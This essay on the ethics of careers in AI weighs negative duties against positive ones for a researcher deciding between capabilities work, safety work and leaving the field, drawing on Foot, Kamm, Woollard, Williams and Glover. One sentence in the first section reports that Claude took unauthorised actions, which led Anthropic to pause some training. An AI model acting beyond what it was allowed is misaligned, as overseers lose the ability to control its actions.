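# Is refusing to advance dangerous AI capabilities a stronger duty than contributing to safety work?

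## The two duties and the choice an AI researcher faces

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models at any given time, known as frontier systems. Some of the researchers who build them fear that later models will be dangerous on a very large scale. Jacob Coxon, for instance, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks), as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

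A researcher who shares that fear faces moral demands both to avoid work that may cause great harm and to help make such harm less likely. Philosophers call reasons not to do something negative reasons and reasons to do something helpful positive reasons, and they call either kind duties when they amount to obligations. Malm (1991) treats negative duties simply as duties not to cause harm and positive duties as duties to prevent it. Nobody disputes that people have duties not to harm others, as Lichtenberg (2010) observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, but some philosophers doubt that duties to help exist, and many who accept them worry that they would take over a person's whole life.

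The duty to refuse concerns capabilities work, which is research or engineering whose main effect is to enable AI systems to do more. The duty to contribute concerns safety work, which is research, engineering or policy work meant to make harm from AI less likely. Because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its intention, a single project can be both. This overlap causes many of the difficulties discussed below.

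### Four options

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, has just finished a doctorate in machine learning and thinks there is a real chance that frontier systems will cause a catastrophe within her lifetime. She has four options.

A frontier company offers an AI researcher a job in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. She would help make the next model bigger and better. She could instead join the company's safety team and study whether its models do what their developers intend. She could also take a safety job at an outside institute, which might be a nonprofit that works on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as METR or Apollo Research, or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Or she could leave AI and teach mathematics.

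| Option | Does she keep out of advancing dangerous capabilities? | Does she help make AI safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining job at a frontier company | No | No, at least not directly |
| Safety job at the same company | Open to dispute | Yes |
| Safety job at an outside institute | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving the field | Yes | No |

For most pairs of options, the two duties do not conflict. If Ines can get the outside job and would do as much good there as anywhere else, she should take it under either duty. If her only options are pretraining and teaching, the negative duty favours teaching and the positive duty gives her little reason to choose pretraining. The duties conflict when the outside institute turns her down and she has to choose between the company's safety team and teaching. They conflict less sharply when both safety jobs are open but she would achieve far more inside the company,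 since the outside job then fulfils the positive duty less well.

She might well achieve more inside a frontier AI company. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, sets out the reasons in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024). Safety researchers at these companies may have stronger models to study, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. People who write a company's safety policies have access to the staff and systems the policies cover. Jobs elsewhere carry less risk of doing harm, and less risk that colleagues will gradually talk a newcomer out of her worries.

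Whether the inside safety job breaches the negative duty is harder to settle. 80,000 Hours argues that a person can do risk-reducing work in such a role even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. Protecting a model from theft, for example, is useful whoever owns the model. But safety research can also make a model more useful, which attracts customers and further development. Ines also cannot be sure that she will be doing the same job in two years, because companies can move staff between the two kinds of work. In 2026, after incidents in which its model Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those moves were towards safety,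 but 80,000 Hours has also heard of pressure in the other direction, with companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for different ones.

The entries for pretraining are more certain, though still open to challenge. 80,000 Hours judges that scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power, probably does most to speed up the arrival of transformative AI. It ranks improvements to model design and data lower, and work after pretraining lower still. That ranking predates reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to training after the pretraining stage. 80,000 Hours also allows that a company with unusually high standards might lower the overall risk by staying ahead of careless rivals. Anyone who believed that of a particular company could count pretraining there as a kind of help.

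Another challenge is that Ines could learn skills in capabilities work that she later uses for safety. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argues that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person in capabilities work adds only about one part in 6,000, while the same person, once trained, might lead a new area of safety research. Ines would then breach the negative duty now to better fulfil the positive one later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical conduct, but it does not say the argument is always wrong. In its general advice, it calls the rule against work that mainly speeds up AI “pretty reasonable” but does not treat it as decisive in every case. It also notes that some people think such work is never acceptable until there is a plan for making AI safe.

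### Perfect and imperfect duties

An older distinction explains why the two demands feel so different. A perfect duty specifies exactly what a person must do or avoid, while an imperfect duty sets an aim and leaves open how much she does for it, when, and for whom. Charity is the usual example of an imperfect duty. Mill (1861) writes in *Utilitarianism* that people must practise it, but “not towards any definite person, nor at any prescribed time”. Kant (1797) argues in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* that such duties allow latitude because they require people to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, and adopting an end does not determine “how and how much” to do for it. He lets people limit one such duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits what one does for one's neighbours, but he does not let them drop the end whenever it is inconvenient.

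Ines's positive duty looks imperfect. She could meet it by studying models, drafting regulations, giving away part of her salary, or spending two years learning first. *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads Kant as allowing a person with an imperfect duty to do no good at times, so long as she does a reasonable amount over the years. The entry also describes a further permission, defended by some philosophers, to choose the main course of one's own life even when another career would benefit others slightly more. Her negative duty does not allow this flexibility. If joining the pretraining team is wrong, she cannot join it for a year and compensate afterwards.

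The distinction between negative and positive duties only loosely matches the one between perfect and imperfect duties, though many writers treat negative duties as perfect and positive duties as imperfect. A passer-by who finds a child drowning in a pond has a positive duty to help a particular person at a particular time, and a lifeguard has such a duty by contract.

Negative duties can be vague as well. Lichtenberg argues that they appeal to people partly because they seem easy to keep, since one need only refrain from acts such as killing and robbing. This assumes that one person's act is enough to cause the harm, and that the harm is close at hand. She contrasts such cases with what she calls the New Harms, such as climate change, where each person adds a little to a large effect, perhaps without knowing it. Avoiding these harms takes constant attention and can intrude on a life as much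 as any duty to help.

A frontier system is likewise the product of many people's work. 80,000 Hours counts sales, fundraising and personnel jobs at a frontier company among those that mainly speed the company up. If it is right, "do not take part" rules out far more than pretraining. If those jobs are too remote to count, someone has to say where taking part begins. Until then, the negative duty is a definite prohibition on taking part, but it is rather unclear which work it covers.

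Mill's second test for perfect duties gives a less clear result for Ines. He wrote that a perfect duty corresponds to a right held by a particular person, who is wronged if the duty is broken. When a car is stolen, that person is the owner. If Ines joined the pretraining team, it is less obvious whom she would wrong, since the possible victims include almost everyone and the harm may never come. Perhaps each of them has a right not to face the risk, but unlike the car owner's right, that one needs an argument.

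### Four things “stronger” can mean

Philosophers who agree that negative duties are stricter still disagree about what "stricter" means. Malm rejected existing accounts and proposed another, based on the reasons that can justify or excuse a breach. At least four meanings matter for Ines's choice. Compared with the duty to help, the duty to refuse could be harder to outweigh, more definite in what it requires, more blameworthy to breach, or more suitable for a profession or the law to enforce.

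Most philosophers who call one duty stronger than another mean that it has more weight. They include those who hold the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. In *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, Kamm (1994) offers a way to compare the weight of duties. Suppose a driver can reach her destination by an easy road, where she would run someone over, or by a very dangerous one. The duty not to kill may require her to take the dangerous road. Now suppose a dying person whom only she can help is at the far end of the dangerous road. The same danger may be enough to release her from the duty to go, which would make that duty weaker than the duty not to kill.

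The test shows which duty is stronger, but not by how much. Lichtenberg illustrates this with the drowning child. A bystander has a reason to wade in, and she has an additional reason if she pushed the child into the water. But if the first reason was already very strong, the second may add little. Ines mostly needs to know how much stronger the duty is, because that determines how much good the inside safety job would have to do to justify whatever it adds to the company's capabilities.

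A duty can be definite without being strong. The duty to return a library book by Friday is exact to the day, yet almost anything outweighs it. The advantage of a definite duty is that a person can tell whether she has kept it, which Ines could seldom do with her duty to make AI safer.

Blame follows yet another pattern. For Kant, fulfilling an imperfect duty earns merit (+a), while failing to fulfil it usually earns none (0) and counts as demerit (−a) only if the person has made it a principle to reject the duty. On this view, Ines could teach mathematics without blame unless she had decided that the safety of others was none of her business. But breaching a stricter duty is not always more shameful. Kamm compares a driver who rushes to a hospital to save five friends, foreseeing that she will run over someone on the way, with a person who could save a life but refuses because he stands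 to gain from the death. In Kamm's view, the driver breaks the more stringent duty, but the person who refuses shows the worse character.

Kant held that other people can compel a person to perform duties of justice but not duties of virtue, since nobody can force another to adopt an end. According to Lichtenberg's summary, the political philosopher Robert Nozick held that the state may prohibit people from harming others but may not require them to give aid. Mill thought that others may exact any duty from a person as they exact a debt, though the means may be public opinion or her own conscience rather than a court. In practice, a professional body that forbids a kind of work can check whether a member has done it, but one that tells its members to do enough good has to decide how much is enough for each of them.

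The clearest illustration that a duty can be stronger in one of these senses and not in another is an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A householder has one right against the police entering her home without permission and another against ordinary citizens doing so. The right against the police is weaker in the sense that it is easier to override. Yet when the police break in without justification, their act is, if anything, morally worse than the same act by a private citizen. Quinn's explanation is that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right is overridden.

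The fact that a duty is enforced also doesn't show that it outweighs other duties. The duty not to steal is definite, and courts enforce it. Still, Mill thought that to save a life it may even be a duty to steal the necessary food or medicine, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him work. He added that people dislike saying that justice has given way in such a case, and prefer to say that the theft was not unjust.

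So if a professional society forbade its members to do pretraining work but only encouraged them to do safety work, it would make refusal the more definite duty and the easier one to enforce. Ines would still have to ask whether the good she could do on the company's safety team outweighs what she would add to its capabilities. She could also believe that it would be wrong for her to take the pretraining job and that no court or professional society should punish anyone for taking it.

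## Foot's rescue cases: is harming worse than failing to help?

Philosophers compare harming with failing to help by inventing pairs of cases that have the same outcome but differ in how it comes about. The British philosopher Philippa Foot describes one such pair in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In Rescue I, a party in a jeep is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide when it hears of one person who needs rescuing from some other disaster. There is no time for both, so the rescuers drive on and the one person dies. In Rescue II, the one person lies trapped on the narrow, rocky road to the five, in no danger except from the jeep. The rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him and killing him. If they stop, the five will drown.

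Foot thinks the rescuers may drive on in Rescue I but must stop in Rescue II. The number of deaths cannot explain the difference, since each case is a choice between one death and five. The rescuers' aims cannot explain it either, because in both cases they want to save the five and have nothing against the one.

Foot's explanation begins with how a coroner records a cause of death, by picking out a particular sequence of events that led to it. She asks who started that sequence or kept it going, and calls that person the agent of the death. She thinks the more familiar terms put the moral distinction in the wrong place. Someone who has a man killed does not, strictly speaking, kill him, but morally it seems just the same. The contrast between acts and omissions is also misplaced, because a respirator that a nurse had to turn on each morning would raise the same moral problems as one that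 runs until a nurse turns it off.

Foot then connects agency with rights. The agent of a death normally violates a right to non-interference. A person who merely fails to prevent a death violates, at most, a right to goods or services. Special circumstances can override either kind of right, and Foot accepts Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying a house to stop a fire from spreading. But interference is typically harder to justify than withholding help. In the rescue cases, the danger to the five overrides any claim the one person has to be rescued, but it does not override his claim not to be run over.

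If Ines teaches mathematics, she allows a sequence of events to continue that other people began. Taking a pretraining job looks more like helping to keep it going, although the company might hire someone else if she declined. The company's safety job is closest to a brief example of Foot's, in which making a substance that would save many people exposes one person to deadly fumes. Foot thinks this is wrong even if the poisoning is only a side effect. But the manufacturer in her example knows what the fumes will do, while Ines would know only that her work might make a dangerous model somewhat more capable. Other people would also decide how to use the model.

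Foot also has to explain why it sometimes seems right to harm one person to save five. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone could switch it to a track where it would hit one. Foot thinks he should switch it, because he would be diverting a fatal sequence and not starting a new one. Similarly, people may divert a flood towards an area where fewer will drown, but they may not start a flood to put out a fire. Philosophers still dispute the tram case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the version with a bystander at the switch famous, later decided that the bystander must not turn the tram, because people who would not turn it onto themselves are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger.

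Kamm's variation, which puts five people on each track, suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters even if turning the tram is permissible in the original case. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, the bystander could toss a coin, but it seems clear that she must not turn the tram.

### Why a right against interference might be stronger

Foot relies on a common belief that interference is harder to justify than failing to help. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to explain why. If the rescuers may crush the man on the road whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose, then he has no real say over his own body. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Quinn says that the man's body would seem “to belong to the human community”. For it to be his, his say over it must sometimes prevail against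 the greater needs of others.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument does not support rights against interference in particular. A morality that instead gave priority to people's rights over the upper half of their bodies would be arbitrary, but it would also give them a say that the needs of others could not override.

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to close the gap. In her examples, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital. In one, a boulder blocks his only route, and he pushes it down a slope, where it kills Victor. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but then he would not reach the hospital in time, so he drives on. Woollard thinks most people judge that Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder.

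On Woollard's account, Bob's push is part of the sequence that kills Victor, while his failure to use the car is only a background condition. By pushing the boulder, Bob intrudes on Victor's body, which belongs to Victor. Requiring Bob to use the car would intrude on Bob, because it would put what belongs to him at Victor's service. Woollard argues that nothing genuinely belongs to a person unless morality protects it from both kinds of intrusion. People therefore need a rule against doing harm and some permission to allow it.

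Under this argument, both Ines and the people she might harm have protection. Her working life belongs to her, so she has some freedom to teach mathematics even if her research would do more good. Her wish to help does not by itself entitle her to endanger other people, because their lives belong to them. Neither protection has to be absolute. Woollard accepts that something can belong to a person even if others may take it in certain situations, as long as they may not take it whenever doing so would be for the best.

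### Where doing ends and allowing begins

Critics also question what the distinction between doing and allowing harm consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several tests that Shelly Kagan considered and rejected. On one test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. The test therefore counts the king as doing harm, although he merely allows it. On another test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent reacted differently. This erases the distinction, because a bystander who watches a swimmer drown would also count as doing harm, since the swimmer would have lived if the bystander had saved her.

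Jonathan Bennett proposed that a person does harm, roughly, if most of the ways she could have behaved at the time would have avoided it, and allows harm if most of them would have led to it. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm, since almost anything else she might have done would have spared it, while someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car allows harm, since only a few movements would have saved it. Bennett thought this was the real difference between doing and allowing harm, and that it had no moral importance in itself. He suggested that people think killing is worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid.

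In Quinn's counterexample, if Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so Bennett's test counts keeping still as doing harm, although Henry seems merely to let Bill die. If the bomb has a motion detector instead, almost any movement will kill Bill, and the test counts waving an arm as allowing harm, which seems the wrong way round. Bennett replied that keeping still can be a way of doing harm, as when a man finds himself sitting on someone's chest and suffocates her by not getting up.

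Bennett's test probably does not capture what people mean by doing harm. His demand for an explanation of why the difference matters is harder to dismiss, and Woollard's account is one of the fullest attempts to meet it. But that account relies on ownership. Woollard says that if Bob drives his own parked car out of the boulder's path, he allows Victor's death, but if he drives away Victor's car, he does harm. That seems right, but it means people sometimes have to settle who is entitled to what before they can tell doing from allowing.

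Many kinds of work on AI resemble the parked car more than the pushed boulder. Suppose a model is too unreliable to sell, and Ines's safety research makes it reliable. She has removed an obstacle to whatever the model later does. Foot counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, while Quinn and Bennett count it as doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the view of Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, who put it in between, as enabling harm. They hold that people must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. On this view, Ines would need a stronger reason to take the safety job than to teach mathematics, but a weaker one than she would need to do the harm herself.

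### The bathtub and the pond

James Rachels attacked the doctrine with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones behaves as badly as Smith. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

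Foot can agree about Smith and Jones. People owe a child charity and a special duty of care, so Jones breaches a serious positive duty while Smith breaches a negative one. The two breaches may be equally bad here, but that does not mean they always will be. In Rescue I, saving the five justifies leaving the one person, whereas in Rescue II it does not justify running him over. Jones has nobody else to save and no excuse, so his case cannot show how much it would take to justify letting the boy die.

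Kagan, who opposed the doctrine, also found a fault in the inference. It assumes that a morally relevant factor adds the same amount of badness wherever it occurs, but factors might interact in other ways. A defender of the doctrine could also use the same method to prove the opposite, by citing a matched pair in which killing does seem worse. Kamm questions whether Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the boy back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. The test is strange and not everyone will share her reaction to it, but Foot's reply does not depend on it.

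Peter Singer's drowning child case, by contrast, supports a strong duty to help. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, although it will muddy his clothes. Singer explains this by the principle that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He thinks neither distance nor the presence of other potential helpers changes this duty. If so, it is wrong not to give up a luxury when doing so could save a distant life.

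The pond case shows that a duty to help can be strict when the need is urgent and helping requires little sacrifice, but not that duties to help are as strict as duties not to harm. To test that, we could imagine someone who can reach five drowning children only by pushing another child under. Few people would think this permissible, so one can accept the rule about the pond and still agree with Foot about the road. Foot also says that people often have a strict duty to prevent harm, and that those who do not help can fail grossly in charity.

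Singer's principle makes Ines's fourth option harder to defend. If she could greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe with little sacrifice, the fact that she was harming nobody would not be enough to excuse teaching mathematics instead. She might answer that giving up a career is a much greater sacrifice than muddying a pair of trousers, and that, unlike the passer-by who hears the child's cries, she has no assurance that her help will work.

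### Experiments on omission bias

The arguments so far rely on reactions to cases, which psychologists have measured. They call the tendency to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful action with the same result omission bias. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player about to face a much better opponent, Ivan. John knows that the restaurant's house dressing contains an ingredient that will make Ivan ill. In two endings John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. The students rated John's immorality from 0 to −100, and 37 (65%) rated his silence as less bad than either recommendation. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet, 39 students (68%) judged the silence less bad. Among students who made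 a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points.

John, like Jones in Rachels's bathtub case, wants the harm to happen. Rachels expected people to see no difference between causing harm and letting it happen in such a case, but most of the students saw one. A smaller share did when Spranca and colleagues matched the action and the omission more closely. In their second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. Of the 35 participants who thought the actor's intentions were the same in at least one of the two stories, only 12 judged the action worse than the omission. The researchers had also changed other details, including how they asked the question, so the closer match may not explain the whole drop.

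*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 people online. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so they could not directly compare an action with an omission. Those who read about actions still gave harsher ratings, by a moderate 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. They also judged the harm to be more intentional and saw a slightly stronger link between the actor's behaviour and the result.

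Yeung, Yay and Feldman's meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

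So the tendency is probably real, but the experiments cannot show whether it is a mistake. Spranca and colleagues call it a bias because they assume, partly because of arguments by Bennett and Singer, that actions and omissions are morally equal when intention and outcome are the same. Someone who accepts Foot's argument will reject that assumption and say that the students were responding, perhaps clumsily, to a real difference.

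The experiments also compare actions with omissions, which is not quite the contrast that Foot and Woollard defend, and some participants may simply dislike acting. *Beyond Trolleyology* gives the example of a man who is about to fall from a bridge into the path of a trolley, where his body would stop it and save five people. A person who thinks it wrong to push the man, but also declines to grab his arm to stop him falling, may be showing a preference for inaction rather than respect for a rule against harm.

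The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from an experiment in which Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate a doctor's options for a patient who had left the choice to the doctor. The patient's infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that would prevent this had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In other versions, the patient or a public health official decided, and in half the cases the researchers swapped the percentages. Participants preferred to do nothing when treatment was safer in 13% of comparisons, but preferred treatment when it was more dangerous in only 2%. On average, they rated inaction 16 points higher than action on a scale from −100 to 100. Foot's explanation does not fit well here, because the treatment endangers the same patient it protects and so does not sacrifice one person for another.

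### How much good could justify a harm

Even if Foot is right that harming requires more justification than failing to help, Ines needs to know how much more. Absolutists about a kind of harm hold that no amount of good justifies it. On the threshold view, a duty not to harm holds only until enough good is at stake. Cook defends this view under the name moderate deontology and gives the usual reason for it, that absolutists must accept a moral catastrophe when breaking a rule is the only way to prevent it.

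A simple version of the threshold view needs three quantities. Let h be the expected harm that a job adds, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let g be the expected harm that the job averts, in the same units, and let k be the extra weight on harm one does. The job is permissible if

g > k × h.

Suppose the company's safety job would add 1 unit of expected harm and avert 5. If k is 3, the weighted harm is 3, less than the 5 averted, so Ines may take the job, but if k is 10 she may not. The answer changes when k reaches 5. Someone who thinks doing harm is no worse than allowing it sets k at 1, while an absolutist accepts no finite value. Philosophers have not agreed on a value of k.

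Foot's examples set some limits on k. Rescue II involves one life against five, as Ines's job does, and Foot says the rescuers may not drive on, so k must be at least 5 for running someone over. The tram case also involves one life against five, but Foot permits the harm, so k must be below 5 for diverting a danger. This suggests that k depends on how the harm comes about. Before using the formula, Ines would have to decide whether adding to a company's capabilities is more like driving over someone, diverting a danger or removing a barrier.

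Keeping k the same at every scale is also hard to defend. If k is always 1,000, so that killing one person is permissible only to save more than 1,000, then killing ten million people is permissible only to save more than ten billion. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, so this rule would forbid killing ten million people even to save everyone else on Earth. Someone who finds that unacceptable must let k fall as the stakes rise.

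Such adjustments face an objection that *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) attributes to Larry Alexander, that thresholds are arbitrary and the theory needs them only to avoid counterexamples. The objection has some force, since nothing in Foot's account of rights determines where a threshold should be. But anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save two, and right to kill one to save a million, believes that the answer changes somewhere in between. Being unable to say where is uncomfortable, but it is no reason to give up either judgment.

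The formula's result also depends on what else Ines could do. So far, the alternative has been teaching, which averts nothing. Suppose the outside institute now offers her a job that would avert 2 units and add no harm. The company's job would avert only 3 units more than that, so only those 3 count against its harm. If k is 3, the weighted harm is also 3, and the company's job is no longer permissible because its added benefit doesn't exceed its weighted harm. An error in her estimates could matter as much. With teaching as the alternative and k at 3, doubling h from 1 to 2 raises the weighted harm to 6, which is more than the 5 units she would avert.

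### A small chance of a vast harm

In Rescue II the jeep will certainly kill the man on the road, whereas Ines's work would almost certainly kill nobody. Suppose, purely for illustration, that her joining a pretraining team added one in ten million to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. The expected harm would be 800 deaths, although no individual's risk of dying would rise by more than one in ten million. Her job looks worse than most murders if she multiplies harms by their probabilities, but trivial if she considers what she does to any one person.

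If the duty is kept manageable by applying it only above some chance of harm, it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Suppose the cutoff is 5%. Two acts that each carry an independent 4% chance of killing an innocent person are both permissible, but doing both is forbidden because the combined chance is nearly 8%. Jackson and Smith were criticizing absolutists, but the problem is worse when many people contribute to the same danger. If 1,000 researchers each added an independent one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, each would be far below the cutoff, but the total chance would be about 9.5%.

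Another problem with a cutoff that excludes unlikely outcomes from the calculation is that it makes people indifferent between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. They would treat a one-in-ten-million chance of killing one person just like a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone. For someone in Ines's position, the size of the possible harm is the main reason to worry.

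Without a cutoff, however, the duty could rule out nearly every action. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost any action will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible. The same actions may cause just as many unforeseeable benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill argue that this would not solve the problem, because doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm (summarized by Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025, in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

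Charlotte Unruh avoids this paralysis by assessing an action's risks before its outcome is known. An ordinary car journey may change the distant future in ways that hurt someone, but it does not raise any present or future person's risk of such harm. Unruh argues that the stricter standard for doing harm does not apply to such actions. This argument would not excuse the pretraining job if Ines is right about frontier systems, because by her estimate the job makes everyone's prospects slightly worse.

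In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving may qualify, since people endangered by other drivers can usually travel by road themselves. Frontier AI development is a much less clear case. It may bring great benefits to the people it endangers, but they have had little chance to agree on how much danger is acceptable or how to share the gains.

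The safety job might instead add a small risk and remove a larger one for the same people, so that everyone's overall risk goes down. If Unruh is right, the harm would then need no extra weight, so k would be 1, and averting 5 units would justify adding 1. The man on the road in Rescue II suffers all the harm and gains nothing, but these people would be more like the patient whose treatment is safer than his infection. However, the patient had left the decision to his doctor, and nobody has left this one to Ines or the company. Quinn and Woollard, who care about each person's say over his own body, could therefore still insist on a k above 1.

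## Williams's chemist: declining a job that someone else will take

In Foot's second rescue case, the man on the road survives if the rescuers stop. Someone who declines a job often prevents much less, because the employer can hire another candidate. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends act-utilitarianism, the view that only the total consequences of an action make it right or wrong. Bernard Williams attacks it, partly with a story about a job.

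George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot take it, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George declines, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research faster. The older man is making the offer partly because that chemist's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

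A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. He pairs George's case with one in which he thinks the utilitarian is probably right. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty Indians as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he declines, a soldier, Pedro, will shoot all twenty. The prisoners beg Jim to accept.

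### Integrity and other people's plans

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility. Under this doctrine, if George knows that declining will lead to a worse outcome, he is responsible for that outcome, even though it consists of what another chemist decides to do. Williams allows that Jim would be responsible in some sense for the twenty deaths if he refused, but denies that Jim would make them happen. A captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying, because the soldiers have their own aims and Jim's refusal only leaves them an opportunity to pursue them.

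Williams's appeal to integrity rests on people's commitments, which may be to a person, a career or a cause. One of his examples is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian has to treat George's commitment as one satisfaction among many, which he should give up whenever other people's plans, here those of the laboratory and the zealous rival, mean that doing so would have better results. Williams thinks it absurd to demand that a man set aside a conviction he has built his life around just because of what others have planned, and he calls the demand “in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity”.

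Jim's case shows that Williams does not think integrity always takes priority. He also does not rely on the difference between acting and failing to act, which he considers important but too unclear to settle hard cases. And he does not want George's distress added to the calculation, because one man's bad feelings would seldom outweigh much, and a convinced utilitarian would regard them as irrational anyway.

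Williams gives no rule for telling George's case from Jim's, though he suggests it may matter whether the people at risk are actual and present or hypothetical, future or far away. If it does, Ines's case is closer to George's. The people her work might endanger are real, but the danger is hypothetical and nobody is begging her to take the job.

Williams's argument supports a general duty to refuse less than it may seem to. Integrity gives George a reason to decline the job because he is committed to opposing such weapons. His rival has no such commitment, so integrity gives him no reason to decline. If Ines had never worried about frontier systems, integrity would give her no reason to stay out of pretraining either. A duty that applied to all of them would have to be based on what is owed to the people the work might harm.

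### Clean hands at other people's expense

Smart thinks that anyone who puts a rule above its consequences is open to a charge of heartlessness, because they seem to prefer the rule to preventing avoidable suffering. If the rival's faster research led to more deaths, George would have kept a clear conscience while other people suffered the harm. Williams expected this objection, which he describes as a charge of self-indulgent squeamishness. He replies that the charge depends on treating George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling. George takes it as a sign that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish does not show that he is mistaken.

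Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses a scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but who takes the job because someone else would. Glover calls the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. In Glover's view, someone who follows this principle when the consequences favour taking part keeps his own hands clean, but others will probably suffer for it. He compares such people with an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

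Glover also doubts that people lose their integrity when they discount a moral feeling. Someone may recoil from experiments on animals, then consider their medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was excessive. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt. These examples are good replies to anyone who trusts every qualm, but they are less effective against George, whose opposition to chemical weapons is a settled conviction that he would presumably still hold after reflection.

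Glover also objects that the Solzhenitsyn principle assumes harmful acts are worse than equally harmful omissions. Readers who accept Foot's or Woollard's defence of a similar distinction won't count that against it. But Glover usefully separates judging a decision from judging the person who makes it. If Jim said he could not bring himself to shoot, people might admire the trait that stopped him and still think he decided wrongly.

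### What else a refusal changes

Despite this, Glover thinks a weapons scientist usually has good reason to refuse, because "someone else will do it" leaves out many of the choice's effects. The scientist could look for more useful research, whereas his replacement probably would not have chosen work for its social value. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of the field. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

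Taking the job to slow the work down has its own dangers. A scientist who does as little as he can without being dismissed must continually deceive his colleagues, and Glover doubts that people can easily confine such deception to one part of their lives. The scientist may also come to feel disgusted with himself, which matters because people generally need some self-respect to behave morally.

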